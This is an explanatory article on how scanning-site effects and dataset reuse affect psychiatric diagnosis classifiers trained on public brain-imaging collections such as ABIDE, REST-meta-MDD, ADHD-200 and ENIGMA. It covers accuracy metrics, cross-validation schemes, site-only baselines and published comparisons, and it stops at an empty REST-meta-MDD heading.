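# Site effects and dataset reuse in public brain-imaging benchmarks for psychiatric diagnosis

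## What are ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD, and how is a diagnosis predicted from a brain scan?

Clinicians diagnose autism and major depression from behaviour and interviews, since neither condition has a laboratory test. Researchers have long hoped that brain scans could help with diagnosis. They usually train a classifier, a program that takes measurements of a person's brain and labels the person "patient" or "control". Most of this research uses a few public collections of scans pooled from many hospitals, above all the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE) and, for depression, REST-meta-MDD (MDD stands for major depressive disorder). So many groups use these scans that the collections now serve as benchmarks, and readers compare a new method's accuracy on ABIDE with that of older methods. Published accuracies on the same collection range from about 60% to above 95%. To judge such different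 results, readers need to know how a classifier gets from a scan to a label, who is in the collections, and how researchers measure accuracy.

### From a scan to a label

ABIDE uses resting-state functional MRI, which records brain activity while the participant has no task to perform. In the first release, where the median age is about fourteen, a participant typically lies in the scanner for about six minutes. Staff at some hospitals ask participants to close their eyes, while others ask them to look at a cross on a dark screen. Every two or three seconds, the scanner records a signal that depends on the oxygen in the blood and rises and falls with local brain activity. The method suits psychiatric research because people with very different abilities can take part.

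Software then cleans the recording. In *The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange* (2014), which reported the first analyses of ABIDE, Di Martino, Yan and colleagues corrected for head movement, subtracted signals from sources other than brain activity, kept only slow fluctuations between 0.009 and 0.1 cycles per second, and fitted each brain to a common template so that a given coordinate refers to roughly the same place in every brain.

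After cleaning, the boy's scan consists of about 50,000 small cubes of brain tissue (voxels), each with its own time series. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers to Psychiatric Imaging Data* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial that uses ABIDE, describes the next steps. Comparing every voxel with every other would give about 1.25 billion pairs per person, so the researchers average the voxels within each of the 200 regions of the Craddock atlas, which groups voxels that tend to fluctuate together. The boy now has 200 time series. For each pair of regions, the researchers compute the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in step, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they move in opposite directions. Ronald Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), then stretches the ends of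 this scale so that the values are better suited to statistical tests.

The result is a table of correlations with 200 rows and 200 columns, called the boy's functional connectivity. The 200 cells on the diagonal correlate each region with itself. The other 39,800 form identical pairs, because the correlation of region 5 with region 90 is the same as that of region 90 with region 5. That leaves 19,900 distinct numbers, which most classifiers take as input.

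A simple classifier multiplies each of the 19,900 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "autism" if the sum is above zero. Training finds the weights using data from people whose diagnosis is already recorded. The support vector machine, long popular in this field, chooses the weights that leave the widest margin between the two groups. Neural networks replace the single sum with several layers of sums.

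A classifier with 19,900 adjustable weights can almost always separate a thousand people perfectly, even if their diagnoses have been shuffled at random, so a perfect score on the training data is not evidence that it can predict a diagnosis. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues describe two common ways to reduce the number of connections. A filter scores each connection separately, for instance by a t-test between patients and controls, and keeps the best. A wrapper trains the classifier repeatedly and discards the least useful connections each time. Both methods use the diagnoses, so it matters a great deal whether those include the diagnoses of people in the test set.

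### ABIDE

A single research group scans few autistic people, and each contribution to the first ABIDE release included 13 to 79 participants with autism. Studies of that size had disagreed, some reporting too little connectivity in autism and others too much. Small samples also make a classifier's accuracy hard to interpret. If a classifier labels 70% of 40 test subjects correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 for 1,000 subjects. Geneticists had already addressed the problem of small samples by sharing data, and Di Martino and colleagues wanted brain-imaging researchers to do the same.

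They first approached colleagues from an earlier data-sharing project on attention deficit disorder, then invited others through personal contacts, conferences and recent publications. Anyone could join who had already scanned autistic people and matched controls at rest and would share the scans openly. So the data are older than the consortium, and the sites had not coordinated anything beforehand. The contributors agreed afterwards on a minimum of information to supply: age, sex, IQ and diagnosis. Seventeen sites sent in 20 samples, three of them having contributed two each. The total came to 1,112 people aged 7 to 64, of whom 539 had autism and 573 were controls. (Those are the counts in the paper's abstract and on the project's website; the paper's results section prints 533 and 579.)

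The sites' practices therefore differed. ABIDE's official release page, *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*, profiles each site. The California Institute of Technology scanned people aged 17 to 56 with their eyes closed. The Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore scanned children aged 8 to 12 while they looked at a cross. Carnegie Mellon University switched off the room lights and noted that some participants may have fallen asleep. Methods of diagnosis varied too. For 13 of the 20 samples, clinicians combined their own judgment with the standard interview or observation schedule for autism. They relied on those instruments alone for four samples and on judgment alone for three. A quarter of the sites deliberately excluded girls and women. Systematic differences between sites that have nothing to do with the diagnosis are called site effects, and under some conditions a person's site can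 reveal their diagnosis.

The consortium released the data in August 2012. Anyone who registers with two websites may download them for non-commercial research, and the download includes the scans, with facial features removed. The Preprocessed Connectomes Project later ran the ABIDE I scans through four different cleaning pipelines and published ready-made time series for several atlases, including the 200-region Craddock atlas (CC200 in the file names). These files cover 1,035 people, 505 with autism and 530 controls, and a large share of the deep-learning papers start from them.

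Other papers use a smaller group of 871, which leaves out people with incomplete brain coverage or scanner artefacts. Abraham and colleagues used this group, and later studies reused it, sometimes with small changes. *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers to Predict Autism* (2025), for example, drops one more person because a program failed on that scan, which leaves 403 autistic people and 467 controls. Di Martino and colleagues themselves had analysed only 763 people, all male. Two teams that report an accuracy "on ABIDE" may therefore have tested on rather different people.

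ABIDE II followed in June 2016. Di Martino, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism*, describe 487 more people with autism and 557 more controls from 16 institutions, for a total of 2,156 people across both releases. They had found ABIDE I too small to split into discovery and replication samples, and they also wanted more women and better records of accompanying disorders. ABIDE's official page, *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange II*, lists 521 people with autism and 593 controls, probably because the consortium kept accepting contributions after the paper's cut-off date.

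ABIDE II contains new people, but many of them come from the nine of its 16 institutions that had also contributed to ABIDE I. Two of those nine also supplied repeat scans of 38 people from ABIDE I. The consortium keeps these repeat scans in separate folders under the original identification numbers. A researcher who trains on ABIDE I and tests on ABIDE II has to leave them out.

### REST-meta-MDD

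Studies of depression also had small samples, and each research group processed its scans in its own way. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced Default Mode Network Functional Connectivity in Patients with Recurrent Major Depressive Disorder*, counted 38 earlier studies of connectivity within the default mode network, a set of regions that is most active when people turn their attention inward. Eighteen found higher connectivity in depression, eight found lower, seven found both increases and decreases, and five found no difference.

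The consortium responded by pooling data and standardising how it was processed. Twenty-five research groups from 17 Chinese hospitals agreed to collaborate in March 2017. Two months later, their analysts took a two-day course in Beijing. Each group then cleaned its own scans on its own computers, using the same software and settings, and sent only the results to the organisers. The groups contributed data from 1,300 patients and 1,128 controls, again from studies they had already done.

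The scans still differ between sites, despite the standard software. The table of sites published by the REST-meta-MDD consortium lists scanners from three manufacturers. Three of the scanners have a field strength of 1.5 tesla and the rest have 3 tesla. Scan times run from 5 minutes to a little over 8. Group sizes also vary widely. Southwest University in Chongqing supplied 282 patients and 251 controls, more than a fifth of the whole collection, while one group at a Chongqing hospital supplied 32 patients and 6 controls.

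In REST-meta-MDD, a "site" is one research group's cohort, so the 25 sites come from only 17 hospitals. The Second Xiangya Hospital in Changsha accounts for four sites, each using a different scanner. The First Affiliated Hospital of Chongqing Medical University accounts for three, all listed with the same scanner model and type of receiving coil. A researcher who holds out one of those three as an "unseen site" still trains on data from the same hospital and, as far as the table shows, the same kind of machine.

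The patients are also a mixed group. Of the 1,300, 562 were known to be in their first episode and 282 to have recurrent depression; the consortium had no record of either for the other 456. At least 281 were taking antidepressants when scanned, and 318 had never taken any. Yan and colleagues found lower connectivity in the default mode network among patients than among controls, but only in recurrent depression, and their comparisons suggested that medication was a likely reason. A classifier that separates patients from controls in this collection could therefore be detecting the treatment as well as the illness. For their main analysis, Yan and colleagues kept 848 patients and 794 controls from 17 sites, after excluding people with missing information, poor scans or too much head movement, and sites with fewer than ten people in either group. Researchers who build classifiers sometimes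 use this subset and sometimes use most of the full set.

Until January 2020, outside researchers who wanted to use REST-meta-MDD had to submit a proposal, and the consortium checked that it did not overlap with one it had already approved. Since then, anyone who signs a data use agreement and emails a scanned copy can receive a password for the server. According to *The DIRECT consortium and the REST-meta-MDD project* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022), users get anonymised derivatives of the scans (region time series, connectivity measures and maps of local activity) along with age, sex, education and clinical details. The raw scans stay at the hospitals, which protects the patients but means that outsiders cannot redo a cleaning step they doubt, whereas ABIDE users can.

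Both consortia built their collections to compare group averages in samples large enough to give trustworthy results, not to test classifiers. Diagnosing individuals is quite a different task from comparing groups, and Yan and colleagues mention machine learning only in a closing list of possible future uses.

### Counting successes

Accuracy is the share of people whom the classifier labels correctly. It is easy to misread because it depends on the mix of patients and controls. For example, a program that labelled everyone "depressed" without using the scans would be 84% accurate at the Chongqing site with 32 patients and 6 controls.

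Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the mean of sensitivity (the share of patients the classifier labels as patients) and specificity (the share of controls it labels as controls). The program that calls everyone depressed has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, or chance level. For plain accuracy, chance level is the share of the larger group. That share is close to 50% in the full collections, where controls make up 51.5% of ABIDE I and patients 53.5% of REST-meta-MDD, but it can be much higher at single sites. Kassraian-Fard and colleagues avoided the problem by taking equal numbers of autistic and control participants from every site. Standard classifiers reached about 60 to 70% accuracy on the resulting 154 people.

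Both kinds of accuracy depend on the score threshold above which the classifier labels someone a patient, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The curve plots the share of patients correctly flagged against the share of controls wrongly flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control. If two patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two controls score 0.6 and 0.2, the patient scores higher in three of the four patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

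A statistically clear group difference may still be of little use for diagnosis. Yan and colleagues found lower connectivity in patients (p = 0.0002), but the patients' average was only 0.186 standard deviations below the controls'. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that measure alone gives an AUC of about 0.55, and the best possible cut-off labels about 54% of a balanced sample correctly. A classifier that combines thousands of connections may well do better, but each connection provides a signal of roughly this strength.

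### Splitting the data

These scores are meaningful only when the classifier is tested on people who were not in its training data. Researchers rarely have enough people to reserve a large group just for testing, so they use cross-validation. They divide the sample into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The reported score is usually the average over the rounds.

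How researchers divide the sample determines what the score measures. For example, a sample might have twelve people from three sites, A, B and C, with two patients and two controls at each.

| Scheme | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-site, first of four rounds | The other nine people, three from each site | A2, B4 and C1, drawn at random |
| Leave-site-out, first of three rounds | All eight people from B and C | All four people from A |
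| Nested, inside that leave-site-out round | Train on B and compare settings on C, then the reverse | All four people from A, once, with the best setting |

In mixed-site cross-validation, the classifier has trained on other subjects from each test subject's hospital, so the score estimates how well the method would do on new patients from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and recruitment methods. Leave-site-out cross-validation estimates how well it would do at a new hospital, which is closer to what a clinic would need. An independent cohort, collected by another project and used only to test the finished model, is an even harder test.

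Leave-site-out accuracy can depend on whether researchers average it over sites or pool all the predictions. The 870 people in the 2025 comparison of classifiers include 172 from New York University and 11 from Carnegie Mellon. If researchers average over sites, one person at Carnegie Mellon counts almost sixteen times as much as one at New York, and a single changed label there moves that site's accuracy by nine percentage points. If they pool the predictions, everyone counts equally. Researchers do not always make clear which method they used.

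Nested cross-validation is a way to choose a classifier's settings, such as how many connections to keep or how strongly to penalise large weights, without using the test subjects. It can be combined with either of the other two schemes. If researchers try twenty settings and report the best test score, they have used the test subjects to make the choice, and the score will tend to be too high. In nested cross-validation, they choose by splitting the training data a second time. In the example, they would train on B with each setting and check it on C, swap the two, and take the setting with the best average. Then they would retrain on all eight people from B and C with that setting and test once on A. The next outer round, with B held out, may lead to a different setting, so the final average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, rather than any single trained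 classifier.

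## How does a scanning site leave a trace in the data, and when does that trace give away the diagnosis?

Whether a researcher holds out random subjects or whole sites matters largely because hospitals differ in both their scans and the people they recruit. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, call these differences measurement bias and sampling bias. Measurement bias comes from the equipment and procedure, so the same person would get different readings at another site. Sampling bias comes from recruitment, so two sites with identical scanners would still produce different averages if one scanned children and the other adults.

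### Equipment, procedure and people

Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of correction methods, list magnet strength, the receiving coil, voxel size and processing software as sources of site effects. Functional scans also vary with the length of the recording, how staff position and steady the head, what they tell the participant to do (ABIDE's sites differed on whether eyes should be open or closed), and the time of day.

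Scan length is one difference between sites that affects the data. ABIDE recordings contain between 82 and 320 time points, according to *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* (Sen, Borle and colleagues, 2018). A correlation computed from fewer time points is less certain. After Fisher's transformation, its standard error is about 1/√(T − 3) for T independent time points, or 0.11 for the shortest recordings and 0.06 for the longest. (Successive images resemble each other, so the real errors are larger.) The values in connectivity tables from a site with short scans therefore scatter more widely, and a neural network can learn to recognise that scatter without any information about the scanner.

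Researchers cannot always trace a site effect to a known cause. In *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns* (2026), an analysis of brain structure and resting activity, the site label contributed more overall to the patterns than the recorded scan settings did. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026), Tao, Baker and colleagues studied ADHD-200, a pooled collection of scans from young people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They ran the scans through foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on brain scans, to produce a list of numbers for each person. Peking University had scanned three batches of participants with identical scanners and settings, but the third batch formed a separate cluster in the models' output.

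Differences in recruitment are harder to measure. Sites vary in the ages they accept and in how strictly they exclude people with a past illness from the control group. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of depression, where one hospital may see mostly melancholic patients and another mostly patients with the atypical form. Each person in an ordinary pooled collection visits only one site, so equipment and recruitment change together, and researchers can't fully separate their effects using that collection alone.

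### Nine men and twelve sites

Yamashita and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning the same nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, at 12 Japanese sites over 411 sessions. Because the people were the same, any systematic difference between sites had to come from measurement. The team combined these scans with a larger dataset of 805 patients and controls from nine of the same sites. In the larger dataset, about a third of the connections (11,888 of 35,778) differed significantly between sites, even after a strict correction for the number of tests.

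They then fitted a single linear model to both datasets. In simplified form, it treats the strength of each connection as a sum:

connection = overall average + measurement bias + sampling bias + effect of the disorder + individual difference + noise

Scans of the travelling men determine each site's measurement bias. The model treats the rest of a site's difference in the larger dataset as sampling bias, which it estimates separately for controls, depressed patients and patients with schizophrenia. Each term in the model is a list of 35,778 numbers, one per connection, and its standard deviation measures how strongly that factor shifts connectivity.

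| Factor | Standard deviation across connections |
|---|---|
| Differences between individuals | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, controls | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, patients with depression | 0.021 |

In their abstract, Yamashita and colleagues conclude that measurement bias and sampling bias were both at least as large as the differences due to psychiatric disorder. Their results support this for measurement bias. Sampling bias was on average somewhat smaller than the disorder effects, and in the body of the paper they call it only "comparable", although the largest sampling bias at any site exceeded the effect of depression. The estimates also depend on data from nine healthy young men and on the assumption that a scanner shifts everyone's values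 by the same amount. But measurement bias could well be larger in ABIDE, because its sites never tried to follow a common protocol, as the sites in this study did.

The biggest contributor to measurement bias was the phase-encoding direction, which determines whether distortions push the image forwards or backwards. The scanner's manufacturer came next, followed by coil type and scanner model.

Both the size and the pattern of the bias matter for a classifier. Yamashita and colleagues correlated the measurement bias of each of the 12 sites with the effect of each disorder across all the connections. The absolute correlation averaged only 0.13, but it reached 0.31 between depression and Showa University's measurement bias. So a scanner can shift a healthy person's connectivity partly toward the pattern of an illness.

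They also found that a model in which each site draws participants from its own subpopulation fitted the data better than one in which all sites draw from a common population. It also predicted the size of the sampling bias at a held-out site more accurately (p = 0.047). Scanning more people would remove sampling bias only under the common-population model, where differences between sites arise by chance and shrink as samples grow. The evidence is thin because the comparison involved only six sites, but if the result is right, a collection needs many sites as well as many people.

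### When the site becomes a shortcut

Site effects that have nothing to do with the diagnosis are noise, and they usually make a classifier's task harder. They become a shortcut that can raise its score when the classifier can tell which site a scan came from and the share of patients also differs between sites.

Suppose site A has 80 patients and 20 controls, site B has 20 patients and 80 controls, and the scans contain no information about the illness. A classifier can still learn to recognise the scanner and label everyone from A a patient and everyone from B a control. In mixed-site testing it is correct for 80 of the 100 people at each site, so its accuracy is 80%. Its balanced accuracy is also 80% and its AUC is 0.80, so these more careful measures don't reveal the problem either. If the classifier is trained on site A alone, the best rule it can learn is to call everyone a patient.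 At site B that rule is correct for only 20 people in 100, and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Real classifiers sometimes mistake the site. Let *q* be the probability that the classifier identifies the site correctly, and let *p* be the share of the larger group, which is patients at A and controls at B. A correct guess about the site leads to the right diagnosis with probability *p*, and a wrong guess with probability 1 − *p*. If mistakes about the site are unrelated to the diagnosis, then

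accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + 2(q − ½)(p − ½)

Each condition corresponds to one factor of the product. The shortcut gives 50% accuracy if the classifier can only guess the site (*q* = ½) or if each site has as many patients as controls (*p* = ½). In the example above, a classifier that identifies the site 92% of the time would score 75%. One that always identifies the site would score only 55% if the larger group makes up 55% of each site.

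Classifiers can nearly always identify the scanning site from the data. Sen and colleagues did so with 92% accuracy using features of functional scans. Tao and colleagues identified the site of ADHD-200 participants with 85 to 94% accuracy, depending on the model and classifier, but predicted diagnosis from the same features with only 65 to 71% accuracy. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed how the scans clustered by site.

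Tao and colleagues also built the toy case out of real scans. They took controls from one ADHD-200 site, Peking University, and patients from another, the Kennedy Krieger Institute, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It was 100% accurate, as it was when they swapped which site supplied which group. When they included patients and controls from both sites, accuracy fell to 61%. Within Kennedy Krieger alone it was 72%, no better than calling everyone a control, since 61 of that site's 83 participants in the ADHD-200 training set were controls (Colby, Rudie and colleagues, 2012, *Insights into multimodal imaging classification of ADHD*).

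Samples can also become unbalanced across sites unintentionally, because hospitals specialise. In the larger dataset that Yamashita and colleagues used, all 49 autistic people came from Showa University, which supplied only 40 of the 482 controls. Labelling everyone from Showa as autistic and everyone else as a control would give a balanced accuracy of 96% without using the scans.

### What the site label is worth in the public collections

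Anyone with a table of site counts can work out how much the site label reveals. A person who knows only the site does best by giving everyone there the diagnosis of the larger group. If site *s* has *P*ₛ patients and *C*ₛ controls, and the collection has *N* people, the share of correct labels is

site-only baseline = (1/N) × Σₛ max(Pₛ, Cₛ)

In the toy case this is (80 + 80)/200, or 80%.

The REST-meta-MDD counts come from *Multi-feature concatenation and multi-classifier stacking* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which reports 96.9% accuracy for its own method on 1,157 patients and 1,128 controls. The site-only rule, which guesses the more common diagnosis at each site, gets 32 people right at the site with 32 patients and 6 controls, and 30 right at a site with 30 of each. Over all 25 sites it gets 1,287 of 2,285 people right, or 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for calling everyone depressed.

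Much of that small gain comes from three sites with 98 controls and no patients. Luo and colleagues excluded 143 patients, but no controls, because of missing values, which may be why those sites have no patients. Without the three sites, the baseline is 54.4%, and calling everyone depressed gives 52.9%.

The 56.3% is also an in-sample figure, because the rule uses the same people to choose each site's label and to count the successes. Seven of the sites, with 598 people in total, have equal numbers of patients and controls, and the rule classifies half of them correctly. If a researcher left out one person at a time and chose the label from the others at that site, the group that person doesn't belong to would always be larger by one, and the rule would be wrong about all 598. The 56.3% is best read as an upper limit on the accuracy possible from knowing only the site.

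The same sum is possible for ADHD-200, using the counts from Colby and colleagues, and for ABIDE I, using those from Sen and colleagues.

| Collection | People | Always guessing the larger group | Site-only baseline | Balanced accuracy of the site-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 (training set) | 776 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| ABIDE I | 1,111 | 51.6% | 55–56% | about 55% |
| REST-meta-MDD | 2,285 | 50.6% | 56.3% | about 56% |

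ABIDE has a range because one row of the table by Sen and colleagues looks like a misprint. The row lists 23 of the 27 people at Carnegie Mellon as autistic, which makes the column total ten more than the 538 reported in the text.

In ADHD-200, using the site label to predict diagnosis raises balanced accuracy by 13.5 points, from 50% to 63.5%. It raises plain accuracy by only three points, because calling everyone a control is already 63.3% accurate. Two of the seven sites, Pittsburgh and Washington University in St. Louis, contributed 150 controls and no patients to the training set. Sites in ABIDE and REST-meta-MDD have a much more even mix of patients and controls. The site label alone cannot score much above 56% there, so it cannot by itself explain published accuracies of 80 or 90%.

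The baseline can also catch mistakes. *A Multi-Atlas Dynamic Connectivity Transformer Fused with 4D Spatiotemporal Modeling* (Wang, Guo and Guo, 2026) reports 90.2% accuracy on ABIDE I and, as a check, 64.6% for a classifier given only the site label. That classifier must give everyone at a site the same diagnosis, and the site counts limit its accuracy to 55 to 56%. The paper uses labels for ABIDE's 20 samples rather than its 17 sites, but this could add nine points only if patients were split very unevenly between samples from the same site. More likely, the check contains an error. A result of 55 to 56% would strengthen the paper's argument that site identity does not explain the 90.2%, though it has no bearing on other sources of inflation.

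### Do scans add anything to the site label?

For the ADHD-200 Global Competition of 2011, the organisers released data on 776 people for training and asked 21 teams to diagnose another 197 as controls or as having one of two types of ADHD. The highest accuracy, 62.52%, came from a team whose classifier used no scans, only each participant's site, age, sex, handedness and IQ scores (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012, *ADHD-200 Global Competition*). The best entry that used scans, from Johns Hopkins University, reached 60.51%, and that team won the competition. Calling everyone a control would have scored 55.0% on the test participants whose diagnoses the organisers later released.

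Brown and colleagues tried many ways of extracting features from the scans. Several of the resulting classifiers labeled every training participant correctly but did no better than chance on anyone else. On the simpler task of distinguishing ADHD from no ADHD, their best scan-based classifier scored 70.7% in cross-validation, while a classifier using personal characteristics scored 75.0%.

Site was only one of those characteristics. Girls made up 48% of the controls but 17% of the participants with combined-type ADHD, and the controls had higher IQ scores on average. Brown and colleagues give the make-up of the 171 test participants with known diagnoses, so the part that site played can be estimated. Labeling each test participant as ADHD or control, according to which group was larger at the same site in the training data, gets 108 of the 171 right, or 63.2%. Calling everyone a control gets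 55.0%, and Brown and colleagues got 69.0% on the same two-way question using all the characteristics. The site label therefore accounts for more than half of the gain over calling everyone a control. This rule misses all four participants with ADHD among Pittsburgh's nine test participants, because Pittsburgh had contributed only controls to the training set.

Brown and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who concluded that because brain scans carry information about characteristics such as age and sex, a classifier that succeeds with scans may be detecting those characteristics and not the disorder. Caffo, Eloyan and colleagues (2011) responded to the controversy on behalf of the Johns Hopkins team in *SMART thoughts on the ADHD 200 Data Analysis Competition*. As Brown and colleagues summarise the reply, diagnosing individuals is a very demanding test, and a brain measure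 that fails it may still matter biologically. Brown and colleagues agreed, but this argument does not help anyone who wants to use the measure for diagnosis.

Sen and colleagues, including Brown, later tested directly how well site alone predicts diagnosis. They had trained a classifier on structural and functional scans and noticed that some sites had very uneven numbers of patients and controls. Oregon, for example, had 6 patients and 28 controls among the ADHD-200 test participants. A simple model given only site labels reached 66.0% accuracy on ADHD-200 and 55.0% on ABIDE, whereas the scans gave 67.4% and 64.3%. On ADHD-200, the scans seemed to add hardly anything. That comparison may be slightly unfair to the scans, because a rule based on site alone can get at most 111 of the 171 test participants right (64.9%), so the 66.0% probably comes from a different set of people.

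In their other, more telling check, they drew new test sets in which every site had about as many patients as controls, so that a classifier relying on the site would fall to 50%. Their classifier scored 69.9% on ADHD-200 and 63.5% on ABIDE, nearly the same as before. Both scores are well above 50%, even with margins of error of at least seven points for ADHD-200 and five for ABIDE. The classifier was therefore using something other than the share of patients at each site. That could still have been sex or IQ, which differ between patients and controls within a site and which this check did not balance.

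Sen and colleagues were less successful at separating site from diagnosis inside the scans. Most of the variation between sites lay in the first few principal components, the combinations of measurements along which people differ most. When they removed those components, the classifier could no longer predict the diagnosis. Either the disorders affect some of the same measurements as the scanners do, or the classifier had been relying on site. The balanced test sets make the first explanation more likely, and more recent evidence from ABIDE also supports it. *Benchmarking Synolitic Graphs for Autism Classification from Multisite Resting-State fMRI* (2026) reports that classifiers using ordinary correlations reached a balanced accuracy of about 68% and generalised well across sites, even after adjustment for confounding variables.

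## How much does accuracy fall when whole sites are held out?

The most direct check on site effects is to score the same classifier with both mixed-site and leave-site-out cross-validation. If differences between sites inflate its accuracy, accuracy should fall when whole sites are held out. Researchers who have run both tests on ABIDE or REST-meta-MDD mostly report differences of a few percentage points, in either direction. But on a larger collection of structural scans of people with depression, accuracy fell almost to chance when sites were held out.

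### ABIDE

Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016), in *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*, ran both tests on 871 people from 16 sites. They trained linear classifiers on functional connectivity and compared several atlases, connectivity measures and types of classifier. They built some of the atlases from the scans themselves, using only the training subjects, and chose the classifiers' settings by nested cross-validation. They also regressed out site, age and sex by fitting a linear model that predicts each connection from those three characteristics and keeping only the residuals.

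The mixed-site test used 20% of the participants, drawn at random while preserving each site's mix of patients and controls. The leave-site-out test held out whole sites in ten rounds. The comparison was repeated on more uniform subsets of the data.

| Participants | People | Sites | Mixed-site accuracy | Leave-site-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passed quality checks | 871 | 16 | 66.9% ± 2.7 | 66.8% ± 5.4 |
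| Larger sites only | 736 | 11 | 67.9% ± 1.9 | 68.7% ± 9.3 |
| Right-handed males | 639 | 14 | 65.7% ± 4.9 | 65.1% ± 5.8 |
| Right-handed males aged 9 to 18 | 420 | 14 | 65.8% ± 5.9 | 69.7% ± 8.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over the rounds, and chance is 53.7%. On the full sample, average accuracy stayed the same when whole sites were held out, but its standard deviation doubled. Among the boys and young men aged 9 to 18, accuracy was almost four percentage points higher at unseen sites.

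Some features of the design could hide a small fall in accuracy. The scores are averages over the best pipelines, and where a method had several settings to try, Abraham and colleagues kept only the top-scoring 10% of the combinations. Picking the best scores raises the average, and probably raises it more when the scores are noisy, as they are at single sites. The leave-site-out classifiers also trained on more people, about 90% of the sample or more on average against 80%, and accuracy was still rising at the largest training size. Subtracting a hospital's site effect also requires scans from that hospital, so a clinic aiming for the same 67% would have to scan a group of local people before diagnosing anyone.

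Abraham and colleagues compared their result with the 60% that Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) had reached on 964 people from 16 sites in *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism*. Nielsen and colleagues' figure was lower even though their test was easier. They left out one person at a time, so everyone else from that person's site stayed in the training data, and they adjusted for the site's average connectivity. The best of several rules for choosing among 26.4 million connections gave 60.0%, and using all the connections gave 55.7%. The same group had earlier reached about 80% with similar methods at a single site. So on ABIDE, a better pipeline improved accuracy more than training on data from the test person's site did.

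Newer work finds a gap of similar size. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.724 when a random third of the people are held out and 0.709 when whole sites are. The random split leaves only two-thirds of the people for training, which again favours the leave-site-out score. *M2LG-DG* (2026), a method designed for depression and retrained from scratch on ABIDE, averaged 65.2% accuracy and an AUC of 0.717 on two held-out sites, New York University and the University of Utah. The developers picked those sites for their size before training any model, so the results could not have influenced the choice.

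The autism classifier in *A lightweight, end-to-end explainable, and generalized attention-based graph neural network model* scored much higher, and whether its accuracy fell on held-out sites depended on a minor setting, the length of the windows into which each scan was cut. With 30-second windows, accuracy was 81% in five-fold cross-validation and 78% on held-out sites. With 20-second windows, it was 82% and 85%. The developers took the second result as a sign of good generalisation, but held-out accuracy that changes by seven points with window length is too unstable to support that.

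*Beyond Anatomy* (2026) puts typical ABIDE accuracy under strict cross-site testing at 60 to 70%. It reports 95.0% for its own method, on 60 test subjects from sites that also appear in its training data, and warns that this result does not show how the method would perform at new hospitals. The warning is fair, but the comparisons above suggest that testing at new hospitals lowers accuracy on ABIDE by a few points at most. Sharing sites between training and test data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap of 25 points or more between the paper's result and the typical ones.

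### ENIGMA

The depression working group of ENIGMA, an international consortium that pools brain scans, got a very different result. It used structural MRI, which measures the brain's anatomy, not its activity, from 5,365 people (2,288 with depression and 3,077 controls) in 30 cohorts. Each person had 152 measurements: the thickness and surface area of 68 regions of the cortex, and the volumes of 16 structures beneath it. The group trained support vector machines, penalised logistic regressions and random forests, and chose the settings by nested cross-validation.

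They divided the people into ten parts in two ways. The first spread every cohort across all ten parts, with age and sex balanced. The second kept each cohort whole within one part. They then repeated everything after applying ComBat, which shifts and rescales each site's measurements to match the others. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Patients included | Sites mixed | Sites mixed, after ComBat | Sites kept whole | Sites kept whole, after ComBat |
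|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | up to 0.639 | about 0.52 | about 0.51 | about 0.52 |
| Taking antidepressants | 0.716 | 0.534 | 0.560 | 0.483 |
| Not taking antidepressants | 0.564 | 0.529 | 0.564 | 0.528 |

ComBat reduced accuracy almost to chance in the mixed-site test, although the researchers had expected it to help. It made no difference when they held out whole sites, because accuracy there was already close to chance. Before the adjustment, a classifier could tell which cohort someone came from much better than it could tell whether they were depressed, and afterward it could do neither.

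The researchers acknowledge that ComBat might have removed real signs of depression along with the site effects. Another of their checks avoids this problem by leaving the measurements unchanged. They discarded the cohorts that had no controls, dropped people from the rest until each had as many patients as controls, and reran the mixed-site test. Balanced accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. Training on fewer people may explain some of the fall, but the classifiers had evidently been using the cohort as a clue to the diagnosis.

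Accuracy for patients on antidepressants fell from 0.716 to 0.560 at unseen sites, so the higher figure is more likely to reflect differences between cohorts than an effect of medication on brain anatomy. Medicated patients probably came disproportionately from certain cohorts, while controls came from nearly all of them, so selecting these patients made cohort a better predictor of diagnosis. Among unmedicated patients, holding out sites did not change accuracy.

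### REST-meta-MDD

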